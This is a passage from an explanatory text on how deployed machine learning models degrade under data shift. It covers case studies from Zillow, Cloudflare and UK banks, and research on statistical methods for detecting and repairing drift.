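The shock also disrupted a chain of other Instacart models that predict demand, estimate how many orders shoppers can handle and assign the orders. Schaaf says queues outside stores and changing opening hours disrupted the whole chain. Some of the errors probably cascaded, with a bad demand forecast leading to a bad assignment. But queues and opening hours could also have affected each model directly, and the interview includes no error figures that would separate the two effects.

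Other companies gave even less detail. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of leggings and similar clothes rose 350% at Stitch Fix, a clothing retailer whose algorithms recommend items to human stylists. The stylists had to make up for recommendations that no longer matched what customers wanted. At Facebook, translation software had to handle pandemic vocabulary that was new to it. Both accounts are plausible, but the 350% figure measures the change in demand rather than the error in the predictions.

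### Zillow's house-price forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It repaired and resold them, so it had to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later. On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

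Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that it bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down comes to roughly $31,000 for each home bought, or about 8% of the average sale price. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy before it knew its forecasts were too high.

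On the Zillow earnings call that day, Barton said the company had planned to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Its forecasts had been first too low and then too high. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said the forecasts did not keep up with rising prices in the first half of 2021. Prices kept rising in the second half, but much more slowly.

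A slowdown in price growth can cause losses like these even if prices never fall. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and prices have been rising by 2% a month. A forecaster who assumes that this will continue expects a price of $433,000 after four months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house sells for $408,000 instead. A company that paid $420,000 for it loses $12,000 before any costs.

Barton blamed a series of extraordinary events: the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. He thought it naive to assume that nothing similar would happen again. He also said that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but couldn't justify the money it would put at risk if the service grew to 10 or 20 times its size, as it would have to in order to make a steady profit. The closure therefore shows that the forecasts were too inaccurate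 for an unusually demanding purpose. A 5% error that would hardly matter to someone curious about a neighbour's house would be ruinous for a buyer with a 2% margin.

### Other explanations for Zillow's loss

Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures on sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000. Annual growth in the number sold fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%. This drop exaggerates the slowdown in the market, because the May figure compares sales with those of May 2020, when the pandemic was holding the market back. The figures are also only indirect evidence about price forecasts, because they measure sales, not prices.

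Zillow had earlier blamed a shortage of workers to repair its houses, and it still gave limited capacity as the main reason for missing its revenue target. This explanation is not entirely separate from the forecasting errors, because a backlog can make forecasts worse. If a house waits for a builder and sells after six months instead of three, the three-month forecast no longer applies, and the company is exposed to another three months of price changes.

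Zillow's shareholders gave a different account when they sued the company. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises their complaint, which relies partly on former employees. The complaint alleges that Zillow was missing its targets for buying homes and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Managers allegedly added "overlays" that raised offers well above the prices set by the algorithm and the company's analysts. The complaint puts the average increase at 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021.

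The judge had to treat these allegations as true when he decided whether the case could go ahead, and he let most of it proceed. In *Jaeger v Zillow* (2024), the same court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group. Hagens Berman (2024), a law firm that represents them, reports that the judge then paused the case during an appeal.

If the allegations are right, the overlays could account for the whole loss, since they added 4% to 8% to each offer and Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7%. But the overlays may have been a response to bad forecasts. According to the complaint, Zillow had concluded that it was underestimating the rise in prices, so raising the offers by hand may have seemed a sensible correction.

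In June 2021 Zillow also updated its valuation model to react faster to the market. If managers kept an overlay that had made up for the old model's low prices, the improvement would have made offers too high, as in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues describe. The complaint suggests that overpaying also contributed to the backlog, because Zillow tried to save money on repairs and contractors began to refuse the work.

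Zillow's errors may also have cost it more because owners could accept offers that were too high and reject those that were too low. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. If half of its offers were $20,000 too high, half were $20,000 too low, and only owners with high offers accepted, Zillow would overpay by $20,000 on every house it bought, even though its average error across all offers was zero. A backtest on all houses would not reveal this. Zillow's statements include no figures that would show how large the effect was.

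RISMedia reports that Opendoor, a rival home buyer, bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, and it stayed in the business, which suggests that Zillow's problems were at least partly its own. But *One Year Later* (2022) found that Opendoor's write-down per home was nearly identical to Zillow's a year earlier. If two companies with separate pricing systems made similar losses, the business must be risky even without Project Ketchup.

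To separate bad forecasts from bad decisions, an analyst would need four figures for each house: the algorithm's price, the overlay, the price Zillow paid and the resale price. The overlays caused the loss if houses resold for about what the algorithm had predicted, but the forecasts also contributed if houses resold for less.

### How Cloudflare's feature file got too big

Cloudflare's bot management system uses a machine learning model to predict whether each request to a website comes from a person or from automated software. The model reads a file listing its features. Software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so the model can respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

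Cloudflare (2025) describes how this failed on November 18, 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. Before the change, a user who asked for a table's columns saw only those in a database called "default". Afterward, the user also saw the columns of the underlying tables in a second database, "r0". The query that built the feature file did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate rows.

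The system set aside memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, which doesn't quite fit the other figures, since about 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that passes traffic between visitors and a website, and the effect depended on which version a customer used. The oversized file crashed the new proxy, so visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, which marked every visitor as a bot.

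### Wrong scores and no scores

The model made bad predictions only on the old proxy. The new proxy crashed, so the model made no predictions there. An oversized settings file could cause the same crash in a program with no machine learning.

On the old proxy, other software acted on the wrong scores. Suppose a shop's website gets 900 requests from people and 100 from bots, and blocks any request with a score below 30. When every score is zero, it blocks all 1,000 requests, including the 900 from people. The scores then have an AUROC of 0.5 because they no longer distinguish people from bots. Websites that did not use bot scores in their rules were unaffected.

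Even the zeros were caused by a data-quality change, not by conditions unfamiliar to the model. The fault would have had the same effect on a perfectly accurate model. It was fixed by restoring an earlier version of the file, and refitting the model would not have helped.

The crash also made Cloudflare's email security product less accurate at detecting spam, because the product temporarily lost access to a source of information about the reputation of internet addresses. The company saw no critical effect on customers. Most of the other failures the crash caused did not involve predictions. For example, many people couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because its check for human visitors did not load. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the panel again for almost an hour.

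Engineers had a hard time finding the cause because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. They were updating the database one part at a time, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part the query ran on. Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down, although it runs on separate systems. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but the team did not focus on restoring an old file until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

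ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also recorded the errors from about 11:30 and linked them to the point where the bot management feature evaluates requests. Its data confirm the timing and symptoms, but only Cloudflare could trace the errors to a database permission, so ThousandEyes relied on Cloudflare's review for the cause.

The crash at least made the fault obvious. A file with 190 rows would have passed the size check, and if the duplicates had made the scores only a little less accurate, users would have seen no error pages and perhaps nobody would have investigated.

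### What 26 banks told their supervisor

In August 2020 the Bank of England, which supervises UK banks, asked banks and insurers how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Around 35% of banks said the pandemic had made their models perform worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

The results cover 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks with UK operations, so 35% is nine banks. Six insurers also replied, but Bholat and colleagues left them out because there were too few to represent the industry. The survey was voluntary. The 26 banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets, so they are a good sample of the sector by size. But each bank counts equally in the 35%, whatever its size, so one bank's answer changes the figure by almost four percentage points.

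The survey asked banks which "opportunities and challenges" their existing applications had encountered because of COVID-19. Model performance was one item on a list that also included staffing, funding and data supply, and banks rated each effect from large and negative to large and positive. The survey did not ask how many models had got worse, by how much, or how the bank had measured this. A bank with one bad model out of 50 could give the same answer as a bank where half the models had failed. Bholat and colleagues say that their figures don't show how much the effects mattered to the banks' business.

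The survey also had no normal year for comparison, because nobody collected an equivalent figure before the pandemic. Suppose the Bank had asked in August 2019 whether any model had become worse since March, and 20% of banks had said yes. The pandemic would then account for only about 15 of the 35 percentage points, and ordinary ageing of the models would account for the other 20.

Bholat and colleagues suggest that models needed adjusting because of rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) attributes the need for adjustment to a downturn that economic data could not have predicted. Both explanations are reasonable, but they come from the researchers rather than the banks, whose answers don't distinguish covariate shift from concept drift,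 or either from a fault in the data supply.

August 2020 was also too early to judge models that predict default within a year, and payment holidays delayed the outcomes further. A borrower who has lost her job but has permission to skip payments does not yet count as having defaulted. Some banks may have reported that their models were fine because defaults had not yet shown up in the data. Others may have reported a decline because the inputs were unusual, even if the predictions later proved accurate.

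In 2024, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, ran a larger survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. It asked about uses, benefits and risks, and firms placed data quality among the five greatest current risks. The firms reported perceived risks, not numbers of failures, so their answers can't show whether models have become more or less reliable since 2020.

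### Interviews with people who build and run models

Interviewers can ask how a problem started and what happened next, which a tick-box survey can't. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes uses of AI in areas such as health and conservation. The interviewers asked where the data came from, how people judged its quality, and how data problems affected later stages of their work.

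The paper introduced the term "data cascades" for chains of events in which a problem with data causes harm that builds up downstream over time. The term is broader than "cascade" as used here because it includes problems during development, before a model makes any live predictions. For example, a team might find that months of labelling are useless because nobody asked a doctor what the labels should mean.

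Sambasivan and colleagues found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one data cascade in a given project, and 45% had experienced two or more. The most common trigger was a mismatch between tidy training data and the physical world, where, for instance, wind moves a camera or dust settles on its lens. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and nearly always appeared after deployment.

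The researchers chose people in demanding fields, often with scarce data, and asked them specifically about data problems, so the 92% figure is not the share of all AI projects that fail this way. The definition is also broad, covering everything from wasted work to harm to patients. The interviews do show that very different teams recognise the same pattern, and that the delay between cause and effect can be much longer than the few months most tests cover.

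Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, a study of models already in use. The engineers worked on applications including chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance, and described how they developed, tested and maintained their models. They retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. Many also kept an older version as a fallback and added hand-written rules to catch obviously wrong predictions.

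The paper sorts data errors by how easily engineers can see them. Hard errors, such as swapped columns or a negative age, lead to clearly bad predictions. Soft errors, such as a few missing values, still allow plausible predictions, so they are hard to catch. Drift errors build up slowly as live data become less like the training data. Engineers who set up alarms for all three kinds got so many false alerts that they began to ignore the alarms.

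Eighteen engineers are far too few to show how common such practices are, though enough to show that they exist. The interviews also record what the engineers believe works. If an engineer retrains a model daily and sees no serious drift, retraining might be preventing it, or the data might hardly change. To find out which, the team would have to leave one copy of the model without retraining and compare the two.

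### Failures that nobody reports

Self-reports of model failures depend partly on how closely companies monitor their models. Suppose two banks each have ten models, and three of the ten get worse at each. The first bank checks every model weekly, finds all three and reports a decline. The second checks once a year and truthfully reports that it has seen no problem. The more careful bank looks worse on the survey. If banks improve their monitoring, a repeat survey could show more failures even while the models get better.

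Companies know about other failures but never publish them. Zillow had to explain a $304 million write-down because its shares are publicly traded, and Cloudflare's customers could see that their websites were down. A retailer whose forecasts are 5% worse for a month faces no such outside scrutiny, and an engineer may fix the problem without recording it. Banks also had reason to be careful about what they told the Bank of England, because it supervises them.

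A more informative survey would ask each organisation how many models it runs, how often it compares predictions with outcomes, how many models fell below a stated standard in each of the past few years, and how its teams established the cause of each failure. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would help readers judge whether a year was unusual and whether a team that reported few failures had good models or had not checked them.

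## Tests of methods that detect the change

A team can check a live model in three ways. It can test new data against fixed rules, such as a permitted range of temperatures. It can use statistics to compare recent inputs with reference data from a time when the model worked well. Once labels arrive, it can measure the errors directly. Here is what each check would find in four of the grocer's problems:

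| Change | Rules on the data | Comparison of inputs | Errors once labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather feed sends blanks | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm if the model relies on the weather |
| The feed switches to Fahrenheit in January | Alarm only on mild days | Alarm | Alarm |
| The autumn is unusually wet, but forecasts stay accurate | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| A rival shop closes, and more soup sells in the same weather | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

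The last row is an example of concept drift. If the model uses only the weather and the calendar, its inputs haven't changed, so comparing inputs can't reveal the problem, however large the sample.

### Rules on the data

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that input errors can cancel out any gains from better algorithms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes the checks this team introduced at Google. Software compares each row with a schema, which lists the type of every feature and loose limits on its values, such as no negative ages. These checks need no labels and can catch a single bad value before the model uses it.

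The limits must be loose enough to allow real extremes, so they let some errors through. Suppose the grocer accepts temperatures up to 45 °C. In July, a Fahrenheit feed reports a 25 °C day as 77, and the rule catches it. In January, it reports a 5 °C day as 41, which the rule accepts. A limit of 30 would catch that error but also reject real heat-wave temperatures.

Engineers at Meta found such rules necessary but not sufficient. They also tried an alert for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30%. It went off so often without good reason that engineers silenced it. Some got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but gave up because it took too much work. Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands of features, so a few are nearly always broken, and many of these faults don't affect the predictions.

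*PrismaDV* (2026) attributes failures in data checking to rules that ignore how other programs use the data. In its invented example, a company checks its booking records with rules that Amazon's Deequ software derived from a sample of the data. The rules reject data that the programs using the records could have handled, and they miss two problems that crash those programs. One crash happens because the data violate a hidden assumption in a model's training code about a column's overall statistics, a violation that no check of individual values would catch.

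### A false alarm every winter

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of values at or below each possible value z and finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the grocer's reference data are the temperatures from all 365 days of last year, 25% of which were 8 °C or below. This January, 27 of the first 30 days are that cold, or 90%, so D is at least 0.65. For samples of n and m independent days, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when D exceeds about

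1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

which is 0.26 here. The test therefore raises an alarm, and it will do so every January, even in perfectly normal weather. January really is different from the year as a whole, but the alarm is useless if the model has already learned the seasons. It can also hide a real fault, because nobody will notice if the feed switches to Fahrenheit while the alarm is already on.

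Comparing this January with last January solves the problem. If 28 of last January's 31 days were 8 °C or below, the gap at that temperature almost disappears. The smaller reference set also raises the threshold to 0.35, so ordinary differences between the two months are unlikely to cause an alarm. A feed in Fahrenheit would still cause an alarm, because no reading would be 8 or below and D would be at least 0.9.

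Comparing a month with the same month in earlier years requires past data, preferably from several years. If last January was mild and only 60% of its days were cold, a January in which every day is cold gives a gap of 0.4 in the share of cold days and still sets off a false alarm. Past years can also be unrepresentative. For example, an English retailer comparing January 2022 with the previous January would be using a month of lockdown.

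The formula also assumes that days are independent, but cold days come in runs. If each January contains only as much information as ten independent days, the threshold should be about 0.6. The mild January would then cause no false alarm, but the test would miss many smaller changes.

Weekly patterns cause the same trouble. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes a common check that accepts any value within a few standard deviations of the past week's mean. Suppose a website gets 100 visits on each weekday and 150 on each weekend day. The mean is 114 and the standard deviation is 23, so a check that allows two standard deviations accepts values from about 69 to 160. It would miss a fault that loses a quarter of Monday's visits, leaving 75, and would reject a correct count of 300 on Black Friday.

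Meta's system stores a summary of each day's data and compares a new day with many individual past days. Its GATE method also groups features that tend to move together. An alarm counts as justified if a model retrained on the data then performs worse, so unusual data alone is not enough. On Instagram data, the share of its alarms that were justified, known as precision, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. That is a useful gain, but a rise from 10% to 21% would give the same ratio and still leave most alarms false.

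### One test for every feature

A 5% false-alarm rate is manageable for one feature, but if the grocer tests 100 features a day, it can expect five false alarms daily even when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the 100 features gets a rate of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The chance of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, even if the features are related. The correction also makes the test less sensitive, so a feature needs a gap about 1.5 times as large, or 2.2 times as many cases with the same gap, to raise an alarm. The required gap grows slowly with the number of features. With 10,000, it is about 1.9 times as large as for a single feature.

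The grocer also needs to allow for repeated testing over time. A daily test with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can still raise false alarms on about 18 days a year.

### How many cases a test needs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison of detection methods in *Failing Loudly*. They took pictures of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, then added noise to some, rotated some or removed examples of one class. They then checked whether each method detected the change in samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

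An image has too many pixels for easy comparison, so most of the methods first reduce it to a few numbers. The best method overall used the output of the classifier itself. For handwritten digits, this is ten probabilities, one per digit. Rabanser and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each and applied the Bonferroni correction. To their surprise, separate tests generally did about as well as a more elaborate test of all the numbers together. The table shows how often the best method detected a change:

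| Size of the change | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A hospital ward with 20 new patients a day would take 50 days to collect 1,000 cases, and it would still miss most small changes. The exact percentages depend on the alterations the researchers chose, so they won't apply to a ward. The researchers also drew their samples at random, whereas neighbouring cases in a live stream resemble each other. Rabanser and colleagues leave live streams to later work.

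Some of the changes these methods detected did no harm. In one test, the classifier was trained on photographs of objects rotated between 0 and 175 degrees, then tested on the same objects rotated between 180 and 355 degrees. The method detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The methods also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set.

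### Chest X-rays in the first wave

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 conditions. The drift detector compared two samples of 500 images from separate 30-day periods, with 30 days between the periods. It combined a numerical summary of each image with the model's 14 outputs.

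The model's average AUROC stayed fairly stable through the first wave of COVID-19. The detector raised an alarm, but late. Part of the delay may come from the study's design. People avoided hospitals that spring, so the researchers had to lengthen the 30-day periods until each had 500 images.

A stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model was unaffected. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the score could not show whether the model recognised the new disease. Averaging also hides failures on individual conditions. If the AUROC for one condition fell from 0.85 to 0.71, the average over all 14 would fall by only 0.01. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and it could make new mistakes when the reports described a new illness.

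The evidence for the alarm has weaknesses too. The study repeated its test over time without correcting for the number of tests. It also compared samples from different months, so a seasonal change in patients could have contributed to the alarm. Comparing spring 2020 with earlier springs would have been more convincing.

Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each sample, the detector picked up the change when they replaced 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the added patients were 65 or over. They could not explain the difference. When they added men, they had to replace 40% of a 4,000-image sample, and with 500 images the detector missed even the largest change. The first wave must have altered the X-rays much more than adding men would, since 500 images were enough to detect it.

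### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Like the best method in *Failing Loudly*, their detector compares the model's outputs and needs no labels. They simulated live use by moving a 14-day window forward one day at a time. The version they eventually preferred tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time.

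Comparing the whole pandemic with earlier data showed no significant change, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. The longer period probably masked a short disruption, as yearly averages can.

The study's detector also found differences between patient age groups and between hospital types, but not between men and women. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but the reverse did not hold. For patients aged 65 or older, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05.

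At one hospital, the detector detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, D-dimer and BNP (the paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes). The AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It fell further for some other diagnoses, but these figures are uncertain. The margins of error come from training the model five times with different random starting points, so they leave out the chance variation from having few patients in a group. With so many groups, some would also get worse by chance.

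The result for a third blood test is harder to interpret. In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that rises after a heart attack, and the detector found no shift. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the same switch as an example of a change that requires models to be updated. The old test was rarely positive except after a heart attack, but the new one can be positive for many reasons. Perhaps the detector found no shift because troponin had little influence on this model. But the same reading may also have come to mean something different, and comparing outputs can miss that kind of concept drift.

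A hospital knows the date of such a switch in advance, so it doesn't need a statistical test to detect it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a committee keep track of new equipment, software and diagnosis codes, and that frontline staff report anything odd. They cite a study of more than 18 million adults, which found that the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20% when US hospitals changed diagnosis codes in 2015. Staff reports can work too. Nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts.

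### Detectable changes and harmful ones

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take an alarm based on inputs alone. Kore and colleagues want hospitals to monitor inputs even when they have labels, partly because the labelled sample can stop matching the current patients. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, and the model raises false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women. This sample gives an overall false alarm rate of 9.2%, even if nine in ten patients are now women and the true rate is 18.8%.

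Meta's engineers care about data faults only if they make the model worse. An input test can easily flag so many harmless faults that the harmful ones are hard to find. If inputs change noticeably 50 times a year and five of the changes do harm, only 10% of the alarms from a test that catches all 50 are for harmful changes.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and ran them through two public classifiers. One monitor tracked a compressed version of the numbers that each network computes just before its final step, and another tracked the network's outputs. With 200 images in each sample, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised a false alarm in only one or two of 30 tests.

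They then changed the internal numbers in ways that cancel out in the final step. Similarly, in the grocer's formula from earlier, 30 + 2 × temperature + 3 × discount, the forecast doesn't change if the temperature falls by 3 degrees and the discount rises by 2 points. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, though every prediction stayed the same. The output monitor raised none. These tests show that a correct alarm can be irrelevant to a model's predictions, but not how often that happens in a hospital.

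Watching outputs alone is not enough, because the average change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score would worsen but a poor guide to the loss in AUROC, which the internal monitor predicted better. Both classifiers had an AUROC below 0.75, the minimum Badea and colleagues had set, though two better models showed the same contrast between the monitors.

Harm can also occur without any unusual inputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* discusses software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Suppose the software is right for 95% of images from good cameras and 80% of those from poor ones. If poor cameras supply 10% of the images in testing and 60% in use, accuracy falls from 93.5% to 86%, even though each image resembles ones from the tests. The hospital could detect the change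 by counting the images from each type of camera, but often nobody has recorded or identified the attribute that matters.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews how medical AI gets worse and how to correct it. It treats data monitoring and model monitoring as complementary. It also cites a nine-year study of kidney injury models in which the ranking of patients stayed stable while calibration got worse, as with the US veterans' model.

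### When an early alarm is worth having

The case for input tests depends largely on how long labels take to arrive. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. A check on about 320 labelled cases, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a day, with radiologists' reports soon after, would have enough labels in about a week. It would need 80 days to collect the 4,000 images that Kore and colleagues used in most of their artificial tests, so an input test of that size could easily give a warning later than the check on labelled cases.

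For the bank that approves 1,000 loans a week, by contrast, comparing applicants could raise an alarm in the first week, long before a method that needs labels. The bank has 320 new loans within three days but must wait a year for their labels.

Kore and colleagues suggest using input alarms to decide when to pay experts for labels. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the new cases that look least like the old ones, and found that this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of cases. But these cases may be much harder to predict than the rest, so a random sample of new cases would give a fairer estimate of the current error rate.

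The bank can't use this method, because no expert can say today whether a borrower will default next spring. Until the first borrowers default, the bank has little besides the alarm to help it decide whether to trust its model.

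## Tests of methods that repair the model

After an alarm, a team can refit the model on newer data, change how it treats the unusual months, widen the ranges around its predictions or stop using it. A team can also try to avoid repairs by training the model differently from the start. Predictions often improve after a shock has passed even without a repair, so researchers have to compare the repaired and unrepaired models on the same cases to show that a repair works.

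### Newer data and robust training

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Four hours after each admission, a neural network predicted whether the patient would die or develop sepsis within a week, need a ventilator within a day, or stay for more than three further days. Sepsis predictions worsened most over time. The AUROC of a network trained on patients from 2008–10 was 0.090 lower by 2017–19.

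Ordinary training minimises the average error and ignores the year in which each patient arrived. Guo and colleagues compared it with several methods that use the year to make a model more robust. One gives more weight to whichever period has the largest errors. Others are designed to find patterns that hold in every period, for example by making the network's internal summaries of patients similar across periods. Some versions could also use data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–19, but not their outcomes.

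None of this helped much. With training data from 2008–16, some robust models did slightly better than ordinary ones and others did slightly worse. Newer data made a larger difference. The table shows what would happen to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%:

| Training | Period of use | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2008–10 | 2008–10 | 4 | 25 |
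| Ordinary, 2008–10 | 2017–19 | 5 | 32 |
| Ordinary, 2008–16 | 2017–19 | 3 | 29 |
| Robust, 2008–16 plus recent patients without outcomes | 2017–19 | 3 | 28 |
| Ordinary, 2017–19 | 2017–19 | 4 | 23 |

The model trained on 2017–19 missed one more case than the 2008–16 model but raised six fewer false alarms, so the table doesn't show which is better. By AUROC, the newest model predicted sepsis better. Its advantage came from having more recent data, since it learned from only about 5,000 patients, compared with about 12,000 for the 2008–16 model.

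This is a best case, because the newest model was trained and tested on patients from the same three years. A hospital that retrains in January has no data from the following summer. To protect privacy, the records give each patient's date only to within three years, so the study can't show how quickly a model gets worse or how often to retrain it. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital stays in Maryland, in which models for predicting deaths remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining enough to need retraining.

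Robust training failed, possibly because methods that look for stable patterns can go wrong when the outcome becomes more common. In the Boston data, about 30% of patients had a long stay in 2008–16 and 35% did in 2017–19. If a method forces the predictions for both periods to have the same distribution, the average prediction stays near 30%, which is too low for the later period. Guo and colleagues also found that their procedure for choosing settings mostly picked weak ones, which left the robust models close to ordinary ones. Stronger settings did not improve the results.

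Retraining a model on new cases can make it lose what it learned from old ones, including rare diseases that will appear again. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. A grocer who tunes a model on eight weeks of lockdown data could get worse forecasts for Christmas. Guan and colleagues list some ways to reduce the risk, such as mixing old cases into the new training data or leaving important parts of the model unchanged.

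### Precautions against a shock that has not happened yet

Kagerbauer and colleagues tested whether simple precautions taken before the pandemic could have protected models that predict deaths after surgery. They trained 649 models on operations at the Munich hospital up to December 2019, then tested them on patients from January to March 2020 and from the first wave in April and May 2020. The 269 models without any precautions had an average AUROC of 0.92 for January to March and 0.87 for April and May.

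The researchers tried giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months, and rescaling the numerical inputs to a common average and spread. None of these methods prevented the drop. This isn't surprising for the six-month window, because data from the second half of 2019 contained no more information about COVID-19 than data from 2014 did. A short window can help a model adapt only after a change has happened.

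Rescaling could hardly have helped models built from decision trees. If a tree puts patients over 70 in one group, a tree trained on rescaled ages can put the boundary at the equivalent value and get the same groups. Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried rescaling the pandemic patients separately, using those patients' own average, but these models got worse too. Separate rescaling needs data from the pandemic, and it can hide useful information. The median patient was 58 in the first wave and 56 before it, and separate rescaling makes the two groups look as if they had the same average age.

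The test of weighting is weak evidence against the usual method, which gives errors on older cases less weight. As the paper describes it, the researchers instead multiplied the input values by a number that rose from almost 0 on the first day to 1 on the last, so a 60-year-old who had surgery halfway through would enter the training data as a 30-year-old. This could explain why the neural networks trained this way did much worse even before the pandemic.

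As in the hospital's earlier study, only 22 of the first-wave patients died, so chance could explain part of the drop, even though nearly all the models got worse. The comparison between models with and without precautions is more reliable because both groups were tested on the same 22 deaths.

### Pandemic months in later training data

Data from a shock remain in the records after it ends, so each time people refit a model on those records, they have to decide how to treat them. Economists faced this decision with data from the spring of 2020 in vector autoregressions, which forecast several series at once from the recent values of all of them.

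In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) fitted a vector autoregression (VAR) to 378 months of US data on employment, consumption and prices, from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated March, April and May 2020 like any other months, those three months were enough to make the model's estimate of how the economy responds to a rise in unemployment grow without limit.

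Their remedy is to let the model expect larger errors in those months:

value = prediction from past values + s × ordinary error

The factor s is 1 in a normal month. The estimated values were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. The fitting procedure divides each month's data by that month's s, so its squared error gets 1/s² of the usual weight. April therefore counts about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month.

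Dropping a month gives it zero weight, which is the same as making s infinite. A weight of 1/4,900 is already close to zero, so it makes sense that Lenza and Primiceri got very similar estimates of the economy's behaviour when they left the three months out.

The two treatments differ in how uncertain they make the forecasts. A model fitted without data from the spring of 2020 gives ranges suited to a calm economy. Lenza and Primiceri instead assume that the extra volatility fades by about 20% a month. Starting from 20 in May 2020, s would still be about 2.3 a year later, so the forecast ranges would allow for errors more than twice as large as normal.

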